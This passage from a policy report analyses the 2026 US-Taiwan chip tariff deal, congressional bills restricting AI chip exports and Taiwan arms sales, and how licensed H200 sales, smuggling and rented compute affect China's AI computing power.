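Chips come under a different law, Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the president tax imports that he finds to be a threat to national security. The memorandum gives Taiwanese chipmakers a tariff-free quota based on what they build in America. While a factory is under construction, its owner can import 2.5 times the planned capacity without paying the tariff. Once the factory is finished, the quota falls to 1.5 times its capacity. A company building a plant for 1 million wafers (the silicon discs on which chips are made) could therefore import 2.5 million wafers during construction and 1.5 million a year afterwards (Korea JoongAng Daily, *Taiwan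 trades U.S. investment for tariff relief, setting precedent for Korea’s chipmakers*, 2026). The tariff on imports above the quota would be at most 15%, according to Taiwan's vice premier, Cheng Li-chiun (NOWnews, *台灣列美301最低15%！蝴蝶蘭、鳳梨酥保豁免 鄭麗君拚定案*).

The trade agreement would require more of Taiwan than of the United States. Taiwan would reduce or remove 99% of its tariff barriers to American goods, and it plans to buy about $85 billion of American energy, aircraft and power equipment between 2025 and 2029, according to USTR's *Fact Sheet on U.S.-Taiwan Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*. The opposition Kuomintang has objected to a clause that would require Taiwan to spend at least 3% of its GDP on defence.

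### What the Supreme Court left in place

On 20 February, eight days after the missions signed the trade agreement, Trump ended his reciprocal tariffs to comply with the Supreme Court's ruling on emergency powers. The ruling did not affect Section 232, as the U.S. Department of Commerce and USTR's *Implementing Certain Tariff-Related Elements of a Trade and Security Agreement* (2026) explains, so the memorandum's terms on chips, car parts, wood and aircraft components survived. The two agencies applied the lower rates from 1 May to all of these goods except chips, but did not implement the trade agreement, which had not entered into force.

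The ruling temporarily left Taiwan better off than its deal would have. Taiwanese officials estimated that the deal would lower the average tariff on Taiwan's exports to 12.33%. After the ruling, Washington charged a temporary 10% on imports from all countries, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan-U.S. trade deal still awaiting U.S. notification* (2026). In July it replaced this with tariffs over forced labour, and Taiwan's rate under these is also 10%, according to Focus Taiwan's *U.S. announces Section 301 tariffs; some Taiwan goods to face 10% duty* (2026).

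On 25 November the US Trade Representative proposed returning Taiwan's tariff rate to 15%, in the same overcapacity case in which it proposed 20% for China. Taiwan's rate could be 25% if Washington is dissatisfied with how Taiwan keeps its promises. Cheng expects a final decision by February 2027.

| Term | Agreed in early 2026 | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| General US tariff | 15%, including normal duty | 10% since July; Washington has proposed 15% |
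| US tariff on chips | Zero within a quota, at most 15% above it | Washington has not announced the general chip tariff |
| US tariff on car parts and wood | At most 15% | In effect since 1 May |
| Taiwanese investment | $250 billion | TSMC alone has pledged $200 billion since March 2025, with no timeline |
| Taiwanese credit guarantees | $250 billion | First of five stages, with a fund of $1.25 billion |
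| Taiwan's own tariff cuts | 99% of tariff barriers | Waiting for approval by Taiwan's legislature |

Taiwan's government welcomed the return to 15%. Economy minister Kung Ming-hsin said companies were relieved because they had feared that Washington would add the new tariff to the existing 10%, according to 聯合新聞網's *301關稅15%不疊加、ART與台積電 政院關鍵問答一次看*. Exporters in Japan, South Korea and the European Union would face the same 15%, so their Taiwanese competitors would not be at a disadvantage.

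The chip terms are worth far more to Taiwan than the general rate. Chips and other technology products make up over 70% of its exports to the United States, according to Reuters' *Taiwan says it is confident of keeping previously agreed tariffs with US*. But the memorandum protects Taiwan from a wider chip tariff that the US has not yet imposed. The only new chip tariff so far is the 25% on the H200 and similar re-exported chips, which Trump imposed the day before the memorandum and his administration called a "first phase". In June Cheng said that until the two sides had settled Taiwan's quotas, "the later the better" for a wider tariff, as the Taiwanese news agency CNA reported in *鄭麗君：美232半導體關稅定案前 擬先確認台廠優惠待遇* (2026).

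### How much chipmaking Washington wants

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in January that he wanted to bring "40 percent of Taiwan's entire supply chain and production" to America. He warned that companies that did not build there would probably face 100% tariffs. To justify the policy, the Commerce Department says the American share of global wafer production fell from 37% in 1990 to less than 10% in 2024.

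Lutnick did not explain the 40% figure, but it fits the quota. If TSMC had 40% of its capacity in the United States and 60% in Taiwan, its quota would be 1.5 times 40%, or 60%, which would cover everything it made in Taiwan. The Decoder's *Taiwan agrees to $250 billion US chip investment as Washington cuts tariffs* reports that Mark Li, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, reached the same threshold. Below 40%, TSMC might have to pay tariffs on some shipments, so the quota gives it a reason to move production to the United States until it reaches Lutnick's target, but no reason to go further.

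Cheng replied that the $250 billion reflected plans companies already had, and that the aim was not to move Taiwan's chip industry abroad. Her government says it asked companies about their plans before the deal and that each decides for itself what to invest. The memorandum does not specify how much each company must spend.

Lutnick's own accounting partly supports her. He counted $100 billion that TSMC had pledged in March 2025 towards the total, although the Commerce Department's fact sheet describes the investments as "new". TSMC pledged another $100 billion in July 2026. If both pledges count, TSMC alone has already promised four-fifths of what Taiwan's whole industry is supposed to invest, and it promised half of that before the deal. TSMC attributes its expansion to demand from American customers, and given the AI boom, that demand would be reason enough. The threat of a 100% tariff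 probably made the company more willing to build, but it is hard to say by how much.

### How far the Arizona plants have got

TSMC announced its first plant in Phoenix, Arizona, in May 2020, with a budget of $12 billion. Its planned investment had grown to $65 billion by the end of Biden's term, according to Republic World's *Trump to Break Ground on TSMC’s Arizona Expansion*, and has since reached $265 billion. The plan now includes 10 chip factories, two plants for advanced packaging and a research centre.

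TSMC's first Arizona factory has been producing chips in volume since late 2024 using N4, a 4-nanometre process, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Marks TSMC's Fifth Arizona Expansion Phase*. Lower numbers indicate newer processes, which fit more circuits on a chip. The Decoder dates volume production for Nvidia and Apple to late 2025. TSMC is installing equipment in the second factory, where mass production should start in the third quarter of 2027, according to The Korea Times' *Trump to break ground on TSMC's Arizona expansion in US chipmaking push* (2026). Work on the third had begun by May 2025, according to Evertiq's *TSMC breaks ground on third Arizona fab* (2025).

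On 4 December 2026, Trump attended the groundbreaking for the fifth phase, where TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, announced "another $100 billion". Trump told the audience that the total was now $365 billion, but TSMC then confirmed that it was still $265 billion because Wei's figure was the pledge from July. The company also says it has no timeline for reaching that amount, according to AP's *Trump highlights jobs tied to AI boom in Arizona*. Trump credited his tariffs for TSMC's decision to build in Arizona, but the project predates them, and Biden's administration awarded it up to $6.6 billion in grants and $5 billion in loans, according to The Straits Times' *Trump touts TSMC investment in US chip plant to support AI boom*.

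Capacity is a better measure than dollars. When the two sides signed the memorandum, TSMC expected to have 30% of its most advanced capacity, at 2 nanometres and below, in the United States by the early 2030s. The Financial Times calculated that this was only about 10% of the company's total capacity at the time, The Decoder reports, and the American share could shrink as TSMC expands elsewhere. Lutnick's 40% is still far off, although the July pledge may have raised these figures and TSMC is considering a $22.6 billion factory in Texas, depending on a local tax break.

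### The silicon shield

Some people in Taiwan fear that these factories will make the island less safe. They rely on the idea of a "silicon shield", according to which the world's need for Taiwanese chips protects Taiwan from attack. (China needs those chips too, but its motives are a separate matter.) As an argument about American motives, it has four premises:

1. The United States depends on chips that it cannot get in sufficient numbers outside Taiwan.
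2. A Chinese attack or takeover would cut off those chips or put Beijing in control of them.
3. The fear of losing them is a substantial part of why Washington would defend Taiwan.
4. Factories in the United States would make that loss less costly.

If all four are true, each factory that opens in Arizona gives Washington a little less reason to fight.

There is little doubt that the US depends on Taiwan for advanced chips. TSMC makes about 90% of the world's most advanced chips, and one working factory in Arizona does not change this dependence. Taiwan would also be very unlikely to keep exporting normally during an invasion or a blockade.

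It is much less certain that chips would bring the United States into a war. The former US defence treaty with Taiwan and the Taiwan Relations Act both predate TSMC, and the reasons behind them, such as containing Chinese power, would remain if every chip were made in Arizona. But Taiwan can take only limited comfort from this history, because the United States ended the treaty when its priorities changed.

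Trump might also care more about chips than about those older reasons, but he has not presented chips as a reason to protect Taiwan. He has accused Taiwan of "stealing" the American chip business, which Taipei denies, and his Commerce Department treats dependence on foreign factories as a weakness to correct. So far, Washington has responded to this dependence at least as much by trying to end it as by protecting Taiwan, whereas the silicon shield argument assumes that a country will defend a supplier it cannot do without.

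Whether American factories would make losing Taiwan less harmful to the United States depends on timing. The most advanced production will mostly stay in Taiwan for years, since even TSMC's plan for the early 2030s leaves 70% of it outside the United States. This is a strong objection for the rest of Trump's term, which ends in January 2029, when the second Arizona factory will have been running for less than two years, but it weakens after that. TSMC intends to make 2-nanometre chips and their successor, A14, in Arizona, according to *Trump Breaks Ground On Largest Foreign Investment In US History* (Stein, 2026). Washington may also not need to replace all of Taiwan's advanced production. If 30% of the most advanced capacity could supply the armed forces and the most important data centres, losing the rest would still be an economic disaster, but a president might find it easier to accept.

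Defenders of the deal also argue that investment ties the two economies together. The heads of Apple, AMD, Broadcom and Qualcomm spoke at the December ceremony, and companies like these have a strong interest in TSMC's survival. However, a factory in Phoenix mainly gives Americans a reason to protect that factory, while American investment in Taiwan would give them a more direct interest in the island's safety. The memorandum says that Taiwan will "facilitate" such investment, in chips and defence technology among other industries, but the Commerce Department has published no target for it comparable to the $250 billion going from Taiwan to the United States.

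Taiwan has probably given up less than the argument implies, at least for this decade. Refusing the deal also would not have preserved the status quo, because the United States was threatening Taiwan's largest export industry with a 100% tariff.

### Taiwan's power to refuse

Taiwan is a party to this deal, whereas in the talks between Trump and Xi it is only a subject of discussion. AIT and TECRO's *Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* names both missions as the "Parties", and Taiwan's opposition-controlled legislature has to approve it. If the legislators reject or amend it, the government might have to renegotiate. Wang (2026) reports in *Opposition parties vow strict review of Taiwan-U.S. trade deal* that the Kuomintang has raised concerns about food safety and workers' rights, and that the smaller Taiwan People's Party has complained that the cabinet kept the legislature uninformed during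 the talks. Cheng plans to submit both documents once Washington has settled its final tariff rates.

Rejecting the agreement would be expensive for Taiwan. In January 2026, Trump raised tariffs on South Korea from 15% to 25% because its parliament had been slow to ratify a similar deal. Chung and Ho's sources expected Taiwan's opposition parties to approve the agreement partly for that reason, and to express their objections in non-binding resolutions.

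This deal states the terms of exchange most precisely of all these deals, because the chip quota rises in proportion to the capacity a company builds. It includes no American promise about Taiwan's security. Neither American fact sheet mentions arms sales or the island's defence, and TSMC's extra $100 billion in July did not lead to a decision on the $14 billion arms package.

Taiwan's concessions are also harder to reverse than Washington's. TSMC cannot move a finished factory from Arizona back to Taiwan, but Washington can raise a tariff within months, and its November proposal already includes the 25% rate it could use.

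## Attempts in Congress to take chips and Taiwan out of the bargaining

Trump can offer China chip licences and hold back weapons from Taiwan because the law leaves both decisions largely to the president. Members of both parties want to change that. Chip sales are easier to restrict, because Congress can pass a law forbidding the president to license H200s. Trump can withhold the Taiwan arms package simply by doing nothing, and it is much harder for Congress to make a president act.

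### What Congress can already do

Under the Arms Export Control Act, the president must notify Congress of a major arms sale to Taiwan 30 days before the government can offer Taiwan a contract. Congress can block the sale by passing a joint resolution, but the president can veto the resolution. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Arms Sales* (2026), Congress has never stopped a sale this way. In 1986 the Senate fell one vote short of overriding President Reagan's veto of a resolution against selling missiles to Saudi Arabia, after he had agreed to leave out the most controversial ones. In 2019 Trump vetoed three resolutions against sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and the Senate again failed to override the vetoes.

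Congress cannot start a sale itself, because the president sends the notification only once he has decided to go ahead. The $14 billion package has been waiting for that decision since January, when Congress finished its informal review, and members who support the sale have nothing left to vote on. The president can also waive the 30-day wait by declaring an emergency. Secretary of State Marco Rubio did this in March 2026 for sales to Israel, the United Arab Emirates, Jordan and Kuwait.

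Congress can also give the president new ways to arm Taiwan. The Taiwan Enhanced Resilience Act of 2022, for example, allows transfers from American military stockpiles (Taipei Times, 2025). But the president does not have to use these powers, and in 2025 Trump reportedly declined to approve $400 million in military aid to Taiwan.

BIS does not have to notify Congress before it licenses a chip for China. Committee leaders can demand licence data, but when Mast published the H200 records in November, the approvals in them were at least six months old.

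Congress's strongest tool is to write the controls into statute. BIS could suspend the Affiliates Rule as part of the truce because it had created the rule by regulation, but it could not have suspended an act of Congress. Members usually try to attach such measures to the National Defense Authorization Act because Congress passes it every year and a president who dislikes one provision has to veto the whole bill.

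### The chip bills

| Bill | Main effect | Position on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GAIN AI Act | Chipmakers must serve American buyers before selling advanced chips abroad | Passed the Senate in 2025, but negotiators dropped it from the final defence bill |
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Bans sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and lets Congress review licences for weaker ones | Cleared for the final 2027 defence bill |
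| Chip Security Act | Requires a way to track exported AI chips | Cleared for the final 2027 defence bill |
| MATCH Act | Presses allies to match American limits on chipmaking machines | Cleared for the final 2027 defence bill |

On 3 December, Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to attach the three surviving bills, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Negotiators had not yet published the final text, and both chambers still had to pass it.

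The GAIN AI Act had come close to becoming law a year earlier. MacKenzie's *Senate NDAA Includes US-First AI Chip Sales Provision* describes it as giving American customers the first option to buy. Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support. The bill's sponsor, the Republican senator Jim Banks, says its core principles went into the January 2026 rule on the H200 (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026). The rule limits a company's exports to half of its American sales, which serves the same purpose, but BIS can change that limit without asking Congress.

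Mast introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act on 18 December 2025, ten days after Trump announced the H200 sales. His committee voted 42 to 2 for it in January. Banks and the Democrat Elizabeth Warren introduced a Senate version in April, with two more senators from each party, according to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill.

### How the AI OVERWATCH Act would have applied to the H200

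Mast offered the fullest recent version in June as an amendment to the House defence bill, published as the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). It would make BIS refuse every licence to send China a data centre chip with a total processing performance of 21,000 or more. Chips above 4,800 but below 21,000, such as the H200 at about 15,800, would need a licence and a review by Congress. For chips first marketed after 1 January 2026, the ban would start at 4,800, so Nvidia could not avoid it by designing a new chip just under 21,000.

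If this version had become law after BIS approved the H200 sales, the following would have happened:

1. All existing licences for such chips would have ended at once, including those for the nearly 580,000 H200s.
2. BIS would have had to refuse new applications until 14 days after the Commerce Department gave Congress a strategy for winning the AI race. The amendment sets no deadline for the strategy, so the department could have made this ban long or short.
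3. After that, Commerce would have had to send each application it wanted to approve to two congressional committees at least 30 days in advance, with the buyer's name and the number of chips.
4. It would also have had to certify that the buyer had not supported China's military, intelligence or surveillance services and would not do so. Other certifications cover chip supplies for American buyers and the US lead in computing power.
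5. Congress could have blocked the licence by joint resolution, which Trump could have vetoed.

The certifications would probably have had more effect than the vote. Tencent was already on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, so Commerce could hardly have certified that the government had no information linking it to the military. A resolution against the H200 would have needed two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto, as with arms sales, and might not even have reached a vote. As introduced, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025) gave these resolutions the same fast-track procedure as resolutions against arms sales, but the June amendment left it out.

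*US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) reports that the House passed its defence bill without comparable chip provisions. The final version therefore depends more on the Senate's text. Banks's summary of that text, in WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), includes the certifications but does not mention cancelling existing licences. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the 30-day review has survived.

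Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, call the Blackwell ban permanent, but Eastland reports that it would last at least 18 months. Eastland's account is more recent and matches Banks's summary. An 18-month ban that began in late December 2026 would end in June 2028, about seven months before Trump leaves office. He could then offer Blackwell chips to China again, unless Congress had extended the ban.

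### Tracking chips and restricting the machines that make them

The Chip Security Act would require a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism for chips sent abroad. It would not decide who may buy the chips, but it would make it easier to find out where they went, information the government seems to have lacked about the H200s.

The Semiconductor Industry Association has called such mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", as quoted in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026). But on 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require some foreign customers, companies that rent out AI computing power, to install software that can track its processors for US government audits. Tracking is evidently feasible for at least some customers, though it may be less reliable against a smuggler who wants to defeat it.

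The MATCH Act covers the machines that China would need to make its own advanced chips. American officials would first negotiate with allies such as the Netherlands and Japan, for 150 days according to Faisal. If they had not agreed by then, the United States would impose its controls on their companies. An earlier version of the bill would have banned companies such as the Dutch firm ASML from servicing restricted machines in China. The current version would let them do so with American permission, which the administration could still grant or refuse.

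### The Taiwan bills

The Taiwan PLUS Act would treat Taiwan like NATO members and five other close partners, including Japan and Israel, for US arms sales. Congress's review period would fall from 30 days to 15. The president would also have to notify Congress of fewer sales, because the threshold would rise from $14 million to $25 million for major equipment and from $50 million to $100 million for other defence goods and services. The House Foreign Affairs Committee has approved the bill, according to UDN.

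Under the bill, the two smallest items in the December 2025 package, $96 million of helicopter parts and $91 million of Harpoon repair support, would probably not have needed notification. The administration could have sold them without the public announcement that Beijing usually protests. But they made up less than 2% of that package. The bill would have done nothing for the $14 billion package, because it shortens the review but does not make the president start it.

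Some members also want to make the Six Assurances binding. That would require new wording, since they mostly list things that Washington had not agreed to do in 1982. A ban on discussing arms sales with Beijing would be almost impossible to enforce and would probably conflict with the president's constitutional role in diplomacy. (The similarly named Taiwan Assurance Implementation Act, which the Senate passed in November 2025, is about a different matter. It makes the State Department regularly review its restrictions on contacts with Taiwanese officials, as FAPA's *Senate Passes Taiwan Assurance Implementation Act* (2025) explains.)

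It would be more practical for Congress to monitor delays in arms sales. In a report on 1 December, the Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress could require the administration to report whenever it holds up arms for a foreign partner, according to UDN. The Senate Armed Services Committee has already directed the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, to study delayed sales to Taiwan, Japan, South Korea and the Philippines, and how the delays affect American forces' ability to defend the chain of islands off China's coast.

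Such a study cannot force the release of the package, but it could make the delay more politically damaging for Trump. A reporting requirement would make the administration give Congress one official reason for the delay, whereas Trump and his officials have so far given several.

### Whether tying the president's hands would help

The main argument for these bills is that Beijing has little reason to demand a concession that the president cannot make. If a statute bans Blackwell sales, Trump can tell Xi that he has no power to allow them. Nvidia would also gain less from lobbying him. The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* describes the bills as turning export control from a bargaining chip into law that future presidents could not trade away.

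The same argument applies to the November rule on overseas data centres, which BIS could suspend as it did the Affiliates Rule. The AI OVERWATCH Act's provisions on remote access would prevent BIS from suspending at least part of that restriction.

The argument is weaker where a bill leaves the administration discretion, because Beijing could still ask for more H200 licences or lax enforcement. The Business Times notes that both parties consider BIS short of experts, and that laws tend to be less effective when the executive applies them reluctantly.

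Opponents object that negotiators would lose flexibility. In January David Sacks endorsed a social media post arguing that the AI OVERWATCH Act "handicaps Trump's ability to strategically position the USA favorably against China", according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). The truce partly supports this objection. If the Affiliates Rule had been a statute, Trump would have had to offer a different concession or get a quick vote in Congress, and China's rare earth controls could have hurt American factories in the meantime.

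That is a serious drawback when Beijing is applying pressure, but a much smaller one for the chip sales. The US is not known to have won any specific concession from China in return for the H200, so a ban on Blackwell sales would remove an offer that might not have gained much.

The other main objection is that laws are slow to change. The June amendment would stop BIS from changing the bill's thresholds until two years after the Commerce Department submitted its strategy. In 2023 BIS took only a year to revise its controls after Nvidia designed chips to fit under them. BIS could apparently still add restrictions under its existing powers, so the delay would matter mostly if a control became pointless, for example because China could make an equivalent chip.

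Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman, writes in Townhall that he fears export restrictions will lead chip buyers to avoid American products. In 1998 he voted for a defence bill that put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites without American parts, and the American industry suffered. The comparison suits the MATCH Act and the Chip Security Act, which affect allies and customers in many countries. It suits a ban on sales to China less well, because Beijing is already steering its companies towards Huawei, whether or not Washington lets Nvidia compete.

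### The White House, Nvidia and the new Congress

The White House has been less consistent than Sacks's opposition suggests. Mast said the administration's technical advice had shaped his bill, and Trump has repeatedly said that China should not get Blackwell chips. Banks presents the ban as Trump's own policy written into law, but it would probably rule out the weakened Blackwell chip that Trump considered licensing in 2025.

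Nvidia opposed the AI OVERWATCH Act in January, according to MS NOW's *Bucking Trump, House committee OKs bill to check sales of AI chips*. Huang still argues that keeping Nvidia out of China gives Huawei a protected market. But at a Senate hearing on 3 December, he said the most advanced chips should go to American companies, which was the aim of the GAIN AI Act. Banks reminded him that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against that bill and that Huang had called it "detrimental" to the country. Huang said he did not recall the remark. Nvidia now tells investors to expect no revenue from China, so it has less to lose from a ban than it did a year ago.

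The scandal over Nvidia and Megaspeed also persuaded Republican leaders to support chip restrictions. House Speaker Mike Johnson backed adding them to the defence bill, as did the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries. Republicans have a further reason to act in December, because they will lose control of both chambers in January. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate in the November midterms, according to Lau and colleagues.

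The new majorities will be able to subpoena officials and company records without Trump's consent. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, has promised to investigate the administration and Nvidia's leadership. Democrats may also seek tighter limits than those in the defence bill. In December 2025, Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, proposed banning H200 sales outright.

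The Democrats will still need Republican votes to override a veto, at least 31 in the House and 11 in the Senate if every member votes. Bills that have not passed by 3 January, which may include the Taiwan PLUS Act, will have to start again. The Democrats will not be able to make Trump notify Congress of the $14 billion package, but until he does, they can hold up things he wants from Congress, such as money or the confirmation of his nominees.

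## What the chip sales did to the AI balance

The chip sales have so far given China little computing power, mainly because Beijing kept most of the chips out. By May 2026 BIS had approved chips equal to about a fifth of the AI computing power available to Chinese companies. The H200s that Nvidia sold them in its main quarter of deliveries came to about 2%.

### What makes an AI chip useful

Training or running an AI model consists mostly of multiplying very large tables of numbers, so a chip's arithmetic speed matters most. Analysts usually measure it in "H100-equivalents". ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that they divide the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the figure for Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. An H200 does arithmetic as fast as an H100, so it counts as one H100-equivalent.

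The H20 sold well in China despite its slow arithmetic because memory bandwidth (how much data a chip can read per second) often limits how fast it can run a model. To answer a user, the chip has to read the model's stored numbers again for each piece of text it produces, and a faster processor doesn't help if it has to wait for that data.

Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips, which constantly exchange results, so slow links between them leave chips idle. An Nvidia rack links 72 Blackwell chips, each of which can send 0.9 terabytes a second to any other. Huawei is planning systems of up to 8,192 chips with a similar speed per chip. But according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, distant chips in these systems share parts of the network, so their real speed depends on how well the software divides the work.

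| Chip | Arithmetic speed (H100 = 1) | Memory bandwidth (terabytes a second) | Sale to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 0.15 | 4.0 | Allowed with a licence |
| Nvidia H200 | 1 | 4.8 | Allowed with a licence |
| AMD MI325X | 1.3 | 6.0 | Allowed with a licence |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | 2.5 | 8.0 | Barred |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 0.5 | 4.0 | Chinese product |

The Blackwell and Huawei figures are based on Epoch AI's work. The H20's speed figure comes from the Tom's Hardware article *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China*, which says the H100 is up to 6.69 times faster. The other figures are the manufacturers' specifications.

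Huawei planned to release its best chip, the 950DT, in late 2026. The version it was already selling, the 950PR, does arithmetic at the same speed but has less than half the memory bandwidth. Peak speeds also overstate how well Huawei's chips perform relative to Nvidia's, because Huawei's software is much less mature. When the Chinese company DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete the training and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia.

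### Approved chips and delivered chips

BIS approved nearly 580,000 H200s and about 300,000 other chips, apparently mostly AMD's. If each H200 counts as 1 H100-equivalent and each of the other chips as 1.3, the total is about 970,000 H100-equivalents.

Nvidia had planned to charge Chinese customers about $27,000 for an H200, according to ServerNews' *Потребность китайских компаний в H200 в несколько раз выше запасов NVIDIA*, a Russian report that cites Reuters. At that price, its $2.4 billion in licensed sales in the quarter to late October would equal about 89,000 chips, or the same number of H100-equivalents. Sales in the previous quarter could add at most 40,000. AMD's deliveries are unknown.

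China's total is harder to estimate. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, puts it at 4.6 million H100-equivalents in 2026, including 1 million that Chinese companies rent abroad, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. In April, ChinaTalk estimated 2.8 million, with a 90% range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million, by adding up the chips that China had bought, smuggled, made and rented. A colleague's separate estimate, based on how much computing Chinese models need, was almost the same.

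A forecast from the Chinese side is close to ChinaTalk's. The research firm IDC and the server maker Inspur expected China to have 2,576.5 exaflops of AI computing power in 2026, according to Global Times' *China’s intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026*. If they were counting 16-bit operations, that equals the computing power of about 2.6 million H100s.

The United States has very roughly 33 million H100-equivalents, compared with China's 4.6 million. Epoch AI's figures imply a world total of about 22 million at the end of 2025, and Nvidia's output in 2026 adds about 23 million. The estimate assumes that the American share is still about three-quarters, as it was in early 2025. It is probably low, because it leaves out the chips that Google, Amazon and others made in 2026. *China's AI runs on American chips*, from 80,000 Hours, gives the United States roughly 16 times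 China's total, but ServerNews reports that IFP's 16-fold lead refers to computing power for training. Applied to all of China's H100-equivalents, that ratio would give the United States about 74 million, which is probably more than the whole world has.

| Chips | H100-equivalents | Relative to China's 4.6 million | Relative to America's 33 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved by BIS up to May 2026 | 970,000 | 21% | 3% |
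| H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong | 600,000 | 13% | 2% |
| H200s sold in the quarter to late October | 89,000 | 2% | 0.3% |

The approved chips would equal 35% of ChinaTalk's lower total for China, and the chips sold 3%. The elevenfold gap between approval and delivery therefore matters much more than the choice of estimate. Even the H20 added more computing power than these sales. Before the April 2025 ban, China had imported H20s equivalent to about 220,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026).

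Some of the approved chips might not have been exportable, because the January rule caps exports at half of American sales. *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that the cap would allow 850,000 H200s, more than BIS approved. But by its figures, AMD had sold so few MI325Xs that it could have exported only about 32,000. Either AMD's American sales grew enormously in 2026, or BIS approved far more AMD chips than the company could export under the rule.

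The Hong Kong stockpile matters more for the future. If Beijing let those chips in and found the electricity to run them, China's computing power would rise by about an eighth without any further decision in Washington.

### Rented and smuggled chips

China gets much more American computing power through other channels. IFP expected China to get nearly a third of its advanced computing power from overseas data centres by the end of 2027, and another 7% from smuggled chips. In its forecast, China's total from Chinese-made chips, legal imports, smuggling and overseas rental rises from 4.6 million to 8.8 million H100-equivalents. The rented part rises from 1 million to 2.8 million, which is over 40% of the growth. About 65% of the 2027 total would come from American-designed chips.

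IFP made this forecast before the November rule on overseas data centres. How much the rule reduces the rented share depends mostly on enforcement. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that each 10% of China's rented computing power that the rule stops would put China's most advanced computing a little over a month further behind by the end of 2028.

ChinaTalk puts rented chips at about a fifth of China's computing power in November 2026, in line with IFP's figures for this year. The share rises to a third if only clusters large enough to train leading models count, because companies tend to rent chips in much bigger groups than they can assemble at home. ByteDance and Alibaba also applied to put 1.12 million H200s in their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, more than BIS approved for the whole of China. BIS returned the applications without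 acting on them.

The smuggling estimates are less certain. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It used indictments and press investigations to count the chips that had gone missing on the way to legitimate buyers, then scaled the number up on the assumption that about a quarter of smuggling is discovered. It also estimated sales on China's grey market from the number of dealers and the size of their orders. The two methods gave 530,000 and 700,000.

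This is hard to reconcile with IFP's forecast, since 7% of 8.8 million is about 620,000, and Epoch AI thinks China had probably passed that figure two years earlier. IFP must be assuming less smuggling or counting it differently. Either way, smugglers have brought in several times as much computing power as Nvidia's licensed H200 sales have.

According to 80,000 Hours, Chinese companies also bought more than a million of Nvidia's weaker graphics cards for AI this year, without needing a licence. The export limit of 4,800 units of total processing performance limits each card to 30% of an H200's arithmetic speed, so a million could provide up to 300,000 H100-equivalents. The cards are much less suitable for training large models, but can do some of the work of running them.

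The rented and smuggled chips also include Blackwells, which China cannot legally buy. Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, found numerical traces of Blackwell chips in six leading models from four Chinese companies. The Indian Express reports that American officials had already accused DeepSeek and Moonshot of training models on Blackwells.

None of this measures how good China's models are. Researchers would expect them to be about 13 months behind American models based on computing power alone, but 80,000 Hours puts the actual gap at six and a half months. IFP credits distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one, with closing about half of the expected gap. It estimates that distillation helps Chinese companies as much as quadrupling their chips would. If that is even roughly right, distillation has done far more for China's AI companies than the H200 has.

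### What full deliveries would have meant

How much the approved chips would have helped China depends on what Huawei can make. In January CNAS estimated that China would produce the equivalent of 390,000 H200s in 2026. CNAS averaged a low forecast, in which a shortage of high-bandwidth memory held Huawei back, and a higher one reported by Bloomberg. It thought the rule would allow roughly 890,000 H200-equivalents, more than twice its estimate of China's own production.

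Epoch AI gave a higher estimate for Huawei in September. Based on each kind of memory available to Huawei, it estimated that the company could supply 1.5 million chips, equivalent to 880,000 H100s. About half of those chips use slower memory, and most of the rest depend on stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. With only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's output could stay at about 1% of Nvidia's until 2028.

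IFP's estimate is lower. David Feith of the Hudson Institute cited it in congressional testimony in June, saying Huawei would produce only 1% to 2% as much advanced computing capacity as the United States in 2026. In CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, Chris McGuire, the former official who called the licences "astonishing", estimated Huawei's output at 4% of Nvidia's this year and 2% in 2027, and described even those figures as generous.

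Epoch AI's estimate is the most favourable to Huawei of those expressed in H100-equivalents, so it gives a cautious estimate of the sales' possible effect. It puts Nvidia's 2026 output at about 26 times Huawei's. If China had received all 970,000 approved H100-equivalents on top of Huawei's output, the ratio would have fallen to about 12, roughly halving the American lead in new computing power for a year. The 89,000 that Nvidia sold reduce it only to 24.

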